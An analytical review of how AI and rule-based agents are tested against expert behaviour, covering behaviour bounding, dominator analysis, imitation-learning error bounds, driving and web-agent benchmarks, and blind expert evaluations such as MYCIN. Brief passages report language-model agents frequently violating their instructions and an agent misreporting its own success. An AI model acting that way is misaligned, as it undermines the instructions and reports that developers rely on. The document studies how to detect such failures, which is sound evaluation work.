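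Wallace describes each CLIPS-R test as having three parts: a starting situation, conditions on the final situation (the car must not be out of petrol), and constraints on the order of actions (the agent must unlock a door before opening it). He objects that detailed constraints are about as hard to write as the agent's own rules, and somebody then has to check the constraints. Loose constraints may not catch much. He also asks why developers who can list everything that separates right from wrong behaviour didn't put it in the agent in the first place.

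Murphy and Pazzani's tests were too small to answer Wallace's question. He notes that the two agents in their paper had nine and fifteen rules and did something closer to classification than to flying a mission. The paper itself, *Automated revision of CLIPS rule-bases*, reports an evaluation on three sets of rules.

His objection is strongest for knowledge that nobody thought of, because a developer who forgot an exception when writing the agent will probably forget it again when writing the constraints. It is weaker for ordinary programming mistakes. For example, a constraint that the pilot must call the tower before landing is easy to write without specifying how to land, and it will catch a bug that makes the agent skip the call.

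Agents built on language models provide another answer to Wallace's question, since they may not comply with a constraint that developers put in their instructions. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) mentions AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks its traces against them. Checks with AgentPex showed that agents frequently violate their instructions. For such agents, a separate check is useful even if it contains only rules that were already in the instructions.

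### Behaviour bounding

Wallace and John Laird proposed behaviour bounding in 2003, in which a program works out constraints from traces of the expert at work, so that nobody has to write them. The method depends on the expert to state his goals, which experts can probably do more reliably than they can state the conditions for each action.

The program builds a goal-hierarchy model, a tree with the whole task at the top, subgoals below it and individual actions at the bottom. The tree also records which parts of a goal are necessary, the order in which they come, and details such as altitudes. Wallace illustrates this with a goal called Achieve-Waypoint, which is part of flying a mission:

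1. In the first trace, the pilot sets the altitude to 30,000, computes the heading and sets the heading. The program assumes that all three actions are necessary, in this order and at this altitude.
2. In another trace, he computes the heading before setting the altitude. The program removes the constraint on the order of these two actions, but both must still come before setting the heading.
3. In another, he only sets the heading. The program changes the goal from an "And" node, which requires all three actions, to an "Or" node, which does not always require all of them.
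4. In another, he sets the altitude to 20,000. The program now accepts anything from 20,000 to 30,000.

New traces can loosen the constraints but never tighten them, so the expert's mistakes become part of the standard. If a tired pilot once forgets to set the altitude, the program will no longer treat setting it as necessary. The third step also loosens the constraints too much. The pilot set the heading every time, but an "Or" node doesn't record which actions he always performed, so an agent could now compute a heading and never set it. Wallace suggests labelling each action "always" or "sometimes" instead. He reports a minor improvement in preliminary results but did not test the change in detail.

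To check an agent, the program builds the same kind of model from the agent's traces and compares the two. The expert's model, with all its remaining constraints, is the *upper boundary*. The same tree without the constraints is the *lower boundary*, which shows only which subgoals and actions belong to which goals. The two boundaries create three regions:

| Region | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
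| Within the upper boundary | The agent computes the heading, sets the altitude to 25,000 and sets the heading | Very likely correct |
| Between the boundaries | The agent sets the heading before computing it | Probably incorrect |
| Outside the lower boundary | The agent contacts the tower as part of Achieve-Waypoint, which the expert never did | Incorrect |

Wallace took the idea of boundaries from Tom Mitchell's version spaces, a machine learning method that tracks every hypothesis consistent with a set of examples by storing only the most specific and most general ones.

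The verdicts are less certain than they appear in the table. No expert flew at 25,000 in any of the traces, perhaps for a good reason. An agent outside the lower boundary may only be doing something the expert would also do but had no occasion to do during the recording. Wallace assumes the tree is easier to get right than the constraints. He suggests that developers could draw it by hand with the expert early in the project, since they need to discuss the goals anyway.

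Separating the goals greatly reduces the number of traces needed. In the example with two goals and four ways to achieve each, four traces can be enough, because each trace shows one way to achieve each goal. This works only if the choices are independent. If pilots who attack from above always leave at low level, and those who attack from below always climb away, the program will also accept the two combinations that no pilot uses.

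Wallace calculates that even the lower boundary rules out a huge number of sequences. If a tree has four levels of branching and each goal divides into two, only about one in 640 million orderings of its 16 actions fits the tree. But a faulty agent usually does most things correctly and a few wrongly, rather than performing its actions in random order, so this figure is a poor guide to how many real errors the tree would catch.

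### How many traces are enough

The number of traces needed depends on how many models the program might have to choose between. Suppose the tree has N nodes. Each node is either "And" or "Or", and each pair of nodes may or may not have a constraint that one comes before the other. This allows at most 2^(N² + N) models.

A model that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time will fit m random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, except that the program now has to rule out every bad model instead of one bad agent. To keep the probability of ending up with a bad model below δ, it is enough to have

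m ≥ (1/ε) × [(N² + N) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

The larger of Wallace's two test tasks has 44 nodes. If ε and δ are both 0.05, then

m ≥ 20 × (1,980 × 0.693 + 3.0) ≈ 27,500

Wallace emphasises that the number of traces is polynomial in the number of nodes, which computer scientists usually regard as efficient, but a polynomial number can still be large. If each trace took half an hour to record, an expert would need about seven years of full-time work to record 27,500. The ln(1/δ) term accounts for only 60 of the traces, the same number that the 3/n bound requires for a failure rate of 5%. The rest are needed because there are so many possible models.

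This is the worst case, because it allows for constraints between any two nodes, although the program only orders nodes that belong to the same goal. If every node had three such siblings, N² would fall from 1,936 to 44 × 3 = 132, and about 2,500 traces would be enough. The formula also gives a sufficient number, so fewer traces may be enough in practice. However, it leaves out altitudes and other details, and it assumes that some model of this type can describe the expert's behaviour correctly, which was not always true in Wallace's experiments.

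### Planted errors in two simulated tasks

Wallace used a working program as the expert. He wrote it in Soar, a rule-based system for building agents, and made flawed copies by randomly changing part of their knowledge. He then recorded traces of behaviour and catalogued the errors in them by hand, which took most of the effort. He ran a "family" of experiments for each flawed copy, comparing different subsets of its traces with different subsets of the expert program's.

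| | Object retrieval | Urban combat |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A grid with no chance events | A 3-D video game with frequent outside events |
| Goals and actions in the tree | 32 | 44 |
| Goals and actions in one run | 20–30 | 30–200 |
| Situations in one run | About 65 | About 4,000 |
| Families of experiments | 7 | 6 |

He compared behaviour bounding with two versions of edit distance, one on the sequence of actions and one on the sequence of goals. He used two measures:

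Sensitivity = errors found / errors present in the traces

Report density = errors found / items in the report

If a report has 20 items and four of them each reveal one real error, its density is 0.2, and the developer has to check five items for every error. The density can be above 1 because one item may cover several errors. For example, an agent that contacts the tower after starting to land, instead of before, has made an omission and an intrusion, and Wallace counts the misplacement as a third error. A report that identifies the misplacement gets credit for all three.

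This way of counting favours behaviour bounding, which can report a wrong order as a single item. Wallace argues that one short description of the underlying problem is more useful than several symptoms. That seems right for a developer fixing the agent, but the counting method makes the densities harder to interpret as false-alarm rates.

In six of the seven families in object retrieval, behaviour bounding was at least as sensitive as the two versions of edit distance combined. Its reports were relatively short for the number of errors they revealed.

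The urban combat results were weaker. Behaviour bounding found none of the errors in two of the six families. Both versions of edit distance had more such failures, though they were more sensitive than behaviour bounding in some cases. Their reports contained so many false alarms that Wallace doubts they would have been useful. Where behaviour bounding found errors, its reports had an average density of about 0.2.

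The combat game is better evidence of how the method would perform on a serious agent. It is more complicated, and Wallace says it was built independently of his research, so it was not designed to suit the method.

### Why behaviour bounding missed errors

In the seventh object-retrieval family, the expert program achieved one goal in two ways: it pursued subgoals A, B and then A again, or A and then B. It never pursued only B and then A. The goal-hierarchy model has only one node for A under each goal, so when A appeared both before and after B in the first trace, the comparison program removed the constraint on their order. It therefore missed the error when a flawed copy pursued B and then A, although edit distance on the goals caught it easily.

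This could easily happen with a pilot who checks his fuel before two attacks but checks it again after only one of them. An agent that attacks first and checks its fuel afterwards would satisfy the model, even though the check before the attack was the important one.

Wallace could represent the correct behaviour by adding two artificial subgoals and using the "always" and "sometimes" labels, but somebody would have to know about the problem beforehand. Another solution would be to give A two separate nodes, but the program would then need a way to decide when to add a node. If it added one for every repetition, the model would grow with the length of the trace and learn more slowly.

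Loosening the constraints too far also caused the failures in the two combat families. The combat agents had another problem with what Wallace calls floating operators, actions or goals that respond to events and may occur at any point in the task. Suppose the expert answers a radio call while searching a building, and the program records this as part of the search. If the agent answers its call while walking back, its tree no longer matches the expert's, and the program reports an error. Answering calls during only some searches may also turn the search into an "Or" node, and the program could then miss an agent that leaves out a necessary part of the search.

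When Wallace excluded floating operators from the comparison, the average report density rose from 0.18 to 0.35 in the four families where the method found any errors, so a developer would have to check about three items per error instead of five or six. With these operators excluded, the program can no longer find errors in them, though Wallace points out that it might have missed those anyway. But reacting to unexpected events is a large part of what an expert soldier or pilot does well, and an agent that ignores a call for help shouldn't pass because the comparison leaves out radio calls. It would probably be better to label these operators so that the program could treat them differently, which Wallace expects to take little effort.

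### Five programmers

To test whether the reports save time, Wallace asked five members of the Soar research group to debug two flawed copies of an object-retrieval agent with 78 rules. One copy had an extra rule and the other was missing one. Both still found the object, so nobody could have detected the fault from the final result. Each programmer had a behaviour-bounding report for one copy and used their usual tools for the other. Wallace varied the order and which copy came with the report, and gave everyone a 15-minute lesson on reading the reports.

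The programmers identified the errors faster with the report (p = .0006) and were faster overall (p = .0002). The report made no detectable difference to how long they took to fix an error once they had identified it (p = .85), which makes sense because the report shows where the behaviour differs, not how to change the rules.

The low p-values suggest that the benefit to these five people was not just luck, but we can infer little from them about how large it would be elsewhere. Wallace acknowledges choosing errors that he expected to show the method's effectiveness. The participants also knew something was wrong with each agent. And he compared the report with ordinary debugging tools, so a report based on edit distance might have helped as much on such a simple task.

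He expects a greater benefit on more complex tasks, because developers would otherwise have to read more and longer traces. That is plausible, but the reports from the combat game also contained many more false alarms, which take time to rule out. Nobody measured how long programmers took with those reports.

### A program in the expert's place

All these experiments used a program as the expert standard, so Wallace could compare its knowledge with the flawed copy's and know exactly which differences were errors. Using a program also avoided many of the difficulties of working with people. The program recorded its goals accurately and used the same names for them as the flawed copies did. A human expert may forget to mention a goal, describe it differently on another day, or divide the task in a way that the developers did not expect, and any of these could look like an error by the agent.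 The results therefore probably overstate how well the comparisons would work with human experts. Wallace also warns that the approach may favour behaviour that is easy to program.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Wallace replies that his methods look only at behaviour, so the flawed copies need only make the same visible kinds of error as real agents, and they made every kind in his classification. But an agent whose developers forgot an exception may behave correctly until that exception arises. Wallace's planted errors were less well hidden, because he checked that each error he had predicted appeared in at least one trace.

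This check was necessary for the experiment, but it means sensitivity covers only errors that occurred while he was recording, because comparing the recorded runs cannot reveal an error that none of them contains.

### Essential states from a few passing runs

Behaviour bounding requires the agent and the expert to state their goals. Sharma and colleagues describe a method that needs only a record of what appeared on the screen and what the agent clicked or typed. It learns from 2 to 10 runs known to be correct and is meant for agents that operate ordinary software.

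In the main example, an agent opens VS Code, a program for writing software, and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in only some of the runs. The method combines the correct runs into a single graph, in which paths separate where the runs differ and join again where they reach the same state. It then looks for *dominators*, a concept from compiler design. State A dominates state B if every path from the start to B passes through A. Every path to the search results passes through the main window and the search dialog, so these are essential, while the loading screen is optional because some paths bypass it.

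A new run normally passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state. If it fails, the developer sees which states were missing.

The run may contain anything else in between. If the essential states are A, B, C and D, then A, X, B, Y, Z, C, D also passes. This is sensible for loading screens, but an agent that deleted a file on its way to the search results would pass too, unless this changed one of the essential states. The four methods treat such departures from the recorded runs very differently:

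| Method | Extra action | Missing action | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Always counts as an error | Always counts as an error | Always counts as an error |
| Hand-written constraints | An error only if a constraint rules it out | An error only if a constraint requires it | An error only if a constraint forbids it |
| Behaviour bounding | An error if the expert never did it under that goal | An error if the expert always did everything under that goal | An error if the expert always kept to one order |
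| Dominator analysis | Never an error in itself | An error if every recorded path included the resulting state | An error if it puts essential states out of order |

Edit distance therefore tends to produce false alarms, while dominator analysis tends to miss harmful extra steps. Dominator analysis also checks less as the number of correct routes grows. If some runs open the search dialog from a menu and others use a keyboard shortcut, neither route is essential, so the method does not require any particular step between the main window and the dialog.

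With very few recorded runs, the method can make the opposite mistake and reject correct runs. Suppose a loading screen appears in 80% of correct runs. The probability that it appears in all three recorded runs is 0.8³, or about 51%. The method would then treat the screen as essential and reject the 20% of correct runs that don't show it. With ten recorded runs, the probability falls to about 11%.

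The comparison also requires deciding when two screenshots show the same state. The method first compares the images numerically and, if the result is unclear, asks a language model whether the differences matter. A different error message matters, for example, while a different clock time doesn't. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a test of smartphone agents, provides some evidence that language models can do this kind of work. A language model matched 100 traces to a reference graph and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. That is good agreement, but a single wrong match can change the verdict on a whole run.

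Sharma and colleagues evaluated the method on 28 artificial runs involving a VS Code extension. They built the model from three correct runs and tested it on the other 25, of which 11 were correct and 14 were failures. Software faults caused 11 of the failures, and agent mistakes caused the other three. The method classified all 25 runs correctly as passes or failures.

By the 3/n bound, 25 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, even if the runs were independent. They probably were not, because the researchers simulated the software fault by leaving out the extension, so the 11 software failures seem to repeat one planted fault. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the method would notice other faults.

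The comparison with the agent's own reports of success is also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues give the agent's accuracy as 82.2%, but no number of correct answers out of 25 gives this figure (20 would be 80% and 21 would be 84%). They also mention only two mistakes, one failure that the agent reported as a success and one success that it reported as a failure, which would make its accuracy 92%.

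The method was much worse at finding the cause of a failure. It correctly attributed eight of the 11 software failures and one of the three agent mistakes, or nine of the 14 cases. Attributing every failure to the software would have been correct in 11.

In *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic*, an article for GitHub's blog, Mittal and Sharma (2026) call the results "definitive". Their paper more fairly describes the evaluation as preliminary and leaves a large-scale study for later. They also say the method can't yet detect when a state lasts too long. A wingman that made every turn in the right order but ten seconds late would therefore pass.

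The correct runs in the evaluation came from an agent, so they show how an agent can complete the task rather than how an expert would. Developers could record experts instead, but would need enough runs to cover the experts' different ways of working. The standard would also leave out anything the experts did differently from one another.

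## Simulation studies: when agent and expert end up in different situations

An expert's recorded run is a good standard only while the agent faces the situations in the recording. Suppose an expert and an agent each fly the same simulated mission, and an enemy aircraft appears ahead. The expert turns left to get behind it, and the agent turns right. Both choices are sensible, but the enemy reacts differently to each. Two minutes later, the expert is chasing it north, while the agent has run into a second enemy to the south. The expert never met the second enemy, so the recording contains nothing to compare with what the agent does next.

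Avelino Gonzalez, a computer engineer at the University of Central Florida, described in 1999 how a single choice that differs from the expert's, even a correct one, can lead the agent into a different scenario. After that, the two records are no longer comparable. Recording more expert runs is a partial solution at best, because the sensible ways to fly a mission soon become too numerous to record.

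### Putting the agent back on the expert's path

Gonzalez proposed running the expert and the model side by side. The expert performs the task normally in a simulator, the model receives the same conditions, and a program compares what they do. When they differ, the program resynchronises them by putting the model into the expert's situation, so that one early difference doesn't make everything after it look wrong. In the example, the program would record that the agent turned right, move it to where the expert is now, and continue the comparison.

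But the test doesn't show what would have happened after the right turn. The report contains one discrepancy whether the agent would have won the fight or flown into a mountain. It can't show whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes, because the program corrects them. Resynchronising can also hide a gradual drift. If the agent always flies slightly too far to the left, each reset removes the accumulated error, and the developer sees a series of small discrepancies.

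In an *open-loop comparison*, the agent says what it would do at each step of a recorded expert run. Its answers don't affect the next step, so such errors never build up. In a *closed-loop comparison*, the agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, and the judge compares the whole run. Gonzalez's method is closed-loop between resets, so it becomes more like an open-loop comparison the more often the program intervenes.

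Open-loop comparisons are easy to run and repeat, since developers can use one recording to test a hundred versions of an agent. A closed-loop comparison requires a simulator in which everyone else reacts believably. It would save a lot of work if good open-loop scores guaranteed good closed-loop behaviour.

### How a 1% error rate can ruin a whole run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee is weak. They studied programs that learn to imitate an expert from recordings, a method called behaviour cloning. Let e be the imitator's error rate in situations from the expert's runs, and T the number of steps in the task. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

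cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + eT²

If a mistake affected only the step at which it happened, the extra cost would be at most eT. The second factor of T arises because a mistake can put the imitator in a situation that never occurred in the recordings. The imitator hasn't learned what to do there, so it may get all the remaining steps wrong too, a problem known as compounding error.

Take e = 0.01 and T = 100. The imitator agrees with the expert 99% of the time in an open-loop comparison, which sounds excellent. But eT² is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the bound allows it to get every step wrong when it acts for itself. How many mistakes it actually makes depends on what follows the first one:

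| After a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The imitator is back on the expert's path at the next step | 1 |
| It stays wrong until another mistake happens to cancel the first | 29 |
| It never recovers | 37 |
| It never recovers, and it always makes its mistake at the first step | 100 |

The 29 comes from a formula in earlier work on predicting sequences, quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The last row shows the worst case. An imitator that always gets the first of 100 steps wrong and the other 99 right has an open-loop error rate of 1%, but may get every step wrong in closed loop.

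A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), complicates this picture. It analyses imitators trained with "log loss", which heavily penalises a program for giving a low probability to what the expert did. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, it derives a training guarantee that does not contain T. Unlike the percentage of matching steps, log loss would also expose the imitator in the last row, because it heavily penalises a confident mistake at the first step.

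With continuous actions such as steering, errors can grow faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the gap between imitator and expert grows by at least a constant factor at each step, up to a ceiling. If the gap grew by 10% per step, an error of one centimetre would exceed a metre after 50 steps.

### Asking the expert about the agent's mistakes

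Ross and colleagues' answer to compounding error is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the agent on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the agent perform the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what he would have done in each of them.
4. Add his answers to the training data, retrain the agent, and go back to step 2.

The agent therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. Apart from a small constant, its extra cost is at most ueT, where e is now its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most about 5 instead of 100.

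If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, DAgger and other methods that ask the expert further questions cannot improve on behaviour cloning.

DAgger can help a great deal in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space. A program that had learned only from a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a good distance, so its runs never showed how to get over an obstacle from right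 beside it.

DAgger is a training method, but developers could use its middle steps as a test. They would run the agent, sample the situations it reaches, and ask an expert what he would do there. This measures the error rate that matters for closed-loop performance. It takes more of the expert's time, because a new version of the agent will reach new situations. Developers would also be asking him about trouble he is good at avoiding, and the sugar-factory studies suggest that he may not know the answer.

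### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Bounds describe only the worst case, so researchers have given many driving programs both kinds of test to find out what usually happens. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Among the better half of the models, squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips they completed, where 1 would be perfect.

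Two of the models had similar average errors on the recordings. But when they drove, one completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every one, usually because it mistimed a turn or went the wrong way. The average error covers thousands of images, so a single bad turn barely changes it.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included random disturbances that the expert had to correct. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers added images from cameras facing left and right, which show roughly what a driver would see if the car were pointing the wrong way. This fits Ross and Bagnell's explanation, because both changes added situations away from the expert's path. Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up errors over successive moments, because a steady pull to one side is more dangerous than a random wobble. To their surprise, this did not improve the correlation.

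The older measures were less useful on harder routes. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of one driving model on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Their closed-loop measure, the Driving Score, multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Two open-loop measures with correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score.

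Aich and colleagues did better, at 0.69, by giving more weight to errors at moments when the model is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. Their measure combines several types of error using weights that they optimised, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other models. On a small remote-controlled car outdoors, an ordinary average error predicted the Driving Score better than their measure did.

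The best result so far comes from a test that doesn't ask whether the agent copied the expert. In NAVSIM, an agent plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene, and a program checks where the plan would lead:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each item is scored from 0 to 1. A plan that gets 0.6 for progress and 1 for everything else scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 12 = 0.83, and one that causes a crash with another car scores 0. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight systems. The systems' ranking on NAVSIM had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes.

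The distance between the agent's planned path and the human driver's actual path predicted almost nothing. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, though the figures in their table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither is clearly different from zero. They also cite an earlier study in which a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration, and no information about the road, matched the best systems on this kind of open-loop test.

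The 0.90 also calls for some caution because the eight systems differed in their sensors and training as well as their planning, and a single system's closed-loop score varies by about five points from run to run. Aich and colleagues found that the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their own measure did. They compared closely related systems, which are probably harder to rank than eight systems with Driving Scores from 46 to 89.

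One of the eight, SafeDrive, was the best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road in NAVSIM. It ranked third overall there but fell to fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because the scoring rules they used for the comparison count slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than both of the systems that overtook it in the rankings.

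Two limitations of NAVSIM could cause such surprises. First, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. If the agent cuts in front of a car, that car carries on, while in a closed-loop test its driver might brake or swerve into someone else. Second, four seconds is too short for some errors to matter. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, which lowers its NAVSIM score by about 2%. On a long route, the same car might miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They suggest this "snowball effect" as a possible mechanism but haven't tested it.

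Recorded data can be good enough for testing one component. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 object detectors into the same driving system and found that all its measures of detection accuracy correlated highly with driving results. The researchers calculated accuracy from logs of the test drives, so they measured it in situations the car had reached.

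### Recorded clicks and live websites

Web agents, which use a browser to do things like book a table, raise the same problem. Mind2Web is a benchmark made from recordings of people doing tasks on real websites. As *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) explains, at each recorded step the agent has to pick the right page element, such as a button, and the right action, such as clicking it. A step is scored as correct only if both choices are right, and the agent passes a task only if it gets every step right. If errors were independent, an agent that got 90% of steps right would pass about 35% of ten-step tasks.

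This scoring can be too harsh or too lenient. An agent that uses the search box where the person used a menu gets no credit for the step, just as it would with edit distance. The scoring can be too lenient because the next question starts from the recorded page again, so the agent never has to notice that it has gone to the wrong page and find its way back.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, moved the test to live websites. Of the 650 Mind2Web tasks they examined, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings because the websites had changed. They then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites, and had people judge whether each agent succeeded. OpenAI's Operator was the best of six agents, with a 61% success rate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reported 22 more evaluations on these tasks, with a top score of 42.3%. The agents in both studies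 are now old.

*WebCanvas* (2024) reports that models that did well in static tests, which use recordings, did not necessarily do well on live sites, where its best agent completed 23.1% of tasks adapted from Mind2Web. This is weaker evidence than the driving studies provide, because the paper doesn't report how closely the two kinds of score are related.

Tests on live websites can also mislead. Developers had reported success rates of nearly 90% on one such test, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Many WebVoyager tasks were too easy, and the benchmark's automatic judge often disagreed with people.

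### Comparing many runs at once

Developers can check whether an agent's behaviour over many runs has the same pattern as people's, instead of trying to match individual runs. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set up a competition to do this in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. Waymo wants simulated traffic in which to test its self-driving cars. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They simulate each scene 32 times in closed loop, which means every road user has to respond to what has happened so far.

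Montali and colleagues call simulated road users realistic if they match the actual distribution of scenarios in real driving. Ideally, the challenge would measure this with

−(1/N) × Σ log q(what really happened in scene i)

where N is the number of scenes and q is the probability that the simulator assigns to the real outcome. Lower values are better. It is too hard to estimate this probability for the combined movements of 128 road users, so the challenge uses nine simpler measures:

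- *Movement:* speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- *Interaction:* distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happens.
- *Map:* distance to the edge of the road, and whether anyone leaves it.

Roughly speaking, the 32 runs show how probable each value is in the simulator. Suppose a real car was travelling at 12 metres per second after four seconds. If the simulated car was going at about that speed in eight of the 32 runs, the simulator scores about 0.25 for that moment, and if it was never near that speed, the simulator scores almost zero. *UniMM* (2025) describes the final realism score as a weighted combination of all nine measures. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), collisions carry more weight than distance because they are critical to safety.

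This largely solves Gonzalez's problem. If half of all drivers turn left at a junction and half turn right, a simulator that does the same gets credit whichever way the recorded driver went. But it can't get full marks, because it assigned only a 50% probability to what that driver did. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the behaviour was wrong.

Scores from different years may not be comparable either. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) won the first challenge with 0.5168. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a much simpler traffic simulator. SUMO's higher score probably reflects changes in the measure more than its realism.

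Realism scores are poor at detecting rare errors. Suppose a simulated driver crashes in one of every 1,000 eight-second runs, in scenes where the real driver did not crash. It gives the correct outcome a probability of 99.9%, so its score would fall by only 0.001 even if collisions were all that counted. Yet it would crash about once every two hours and 13 minutes of driving, far more often than drivers crash on public roads. In any one scene, there is a 97% chance that none of the 32 runs contains a crash.

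*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) provides a real example. The model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. Other models, trained by driving among copies of themselves with some human data to keep them from developing strange habits, scored 0.725. But the first model had a higher collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks.

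The nine measures can also miss common errors. None of them covers whether a driver stopped at a red light. Because the challenge scores each measure separately, a driver could have the right mix of speeds and distances but go fast at the wrong moments. Eight seconds is also too short to show whether drivers are getting where they meant to go. If developers compared an agent with fighter pilots this way, it might look normal even if it attacked the wingman before the leader.

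## Blind comparisons: experts judge human and machine work

Experts can often recognise good work even when they can't explain what makes it good, so developers can use their judgment to test an agent without writing a specification. They collect work by people and by the agent, hide who produced each piece, and ask experts how good it is.

Blind comparisons resemble Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a blind comparison, the experts instead judge the quality of the work, so passing for human is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to do well.

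### What blinding removes

Blinding stops experts from judging work by who produced it. They can't mark down an agent's work because they distrust computers, or give a famous colleague's work the benefit of the doubt because they admire him.

A blind comparison works only if the experts can't guess who made the work. A prescription is easy to disguise because it contains little more than a drug's name and a dose, but a slide deck is much harder to disguise. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare documents, slides and spreadsheets made by professionals with ones made by language models. The study removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

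Rewriting everything in a neutral style would hide these clues, but it would also change the work, since layout and wording are part of what a client pays for. Researchers can at least ask the experts to guess the author after each verdict. If the experts guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed, although their guesses may not have affected their verdicts.

Blinding doesn't remove preferences that the experts share, or help them notice an error buried in a spreadsheet.

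### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

MYCIN, a rule-based program from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In the 1970s, its developers ran two unblinded evaluations, which they describe in *The Problem of Evaluation*. Specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases of bacterial blood infection and approved of about 75% of it both times, even though the developers had improved the program in between.

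The developers had hoped for at least 90%, but they didn't know whether 75% was bad, because they hadn't given any doctors the same test. The specialists also knew that the advice came from a computer, which may have made them stricter. One doubted that a computer could have an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a hospital's records. The task was to choose a treatment before anyone had identified the cause.

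1. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each recommended a treatment from the same written summary. The people were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The treatment that the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription.
2. The researchers put the ten prescriptions into a standard format and a random order.
3. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, wrote down their own choice of treatment. They then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a program.

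| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
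| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, and the five specialists averaged 55.5%. If the researchers had tested MYCIN alone, its score would have looked like a failure. The specialists' scores show that 90% was not a realistic target, because the evaluators disagreed too much for anyone to reach it. Two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time, when chance would produce about 50% (a kappa below 0.2). In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had also chosen penicillin, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

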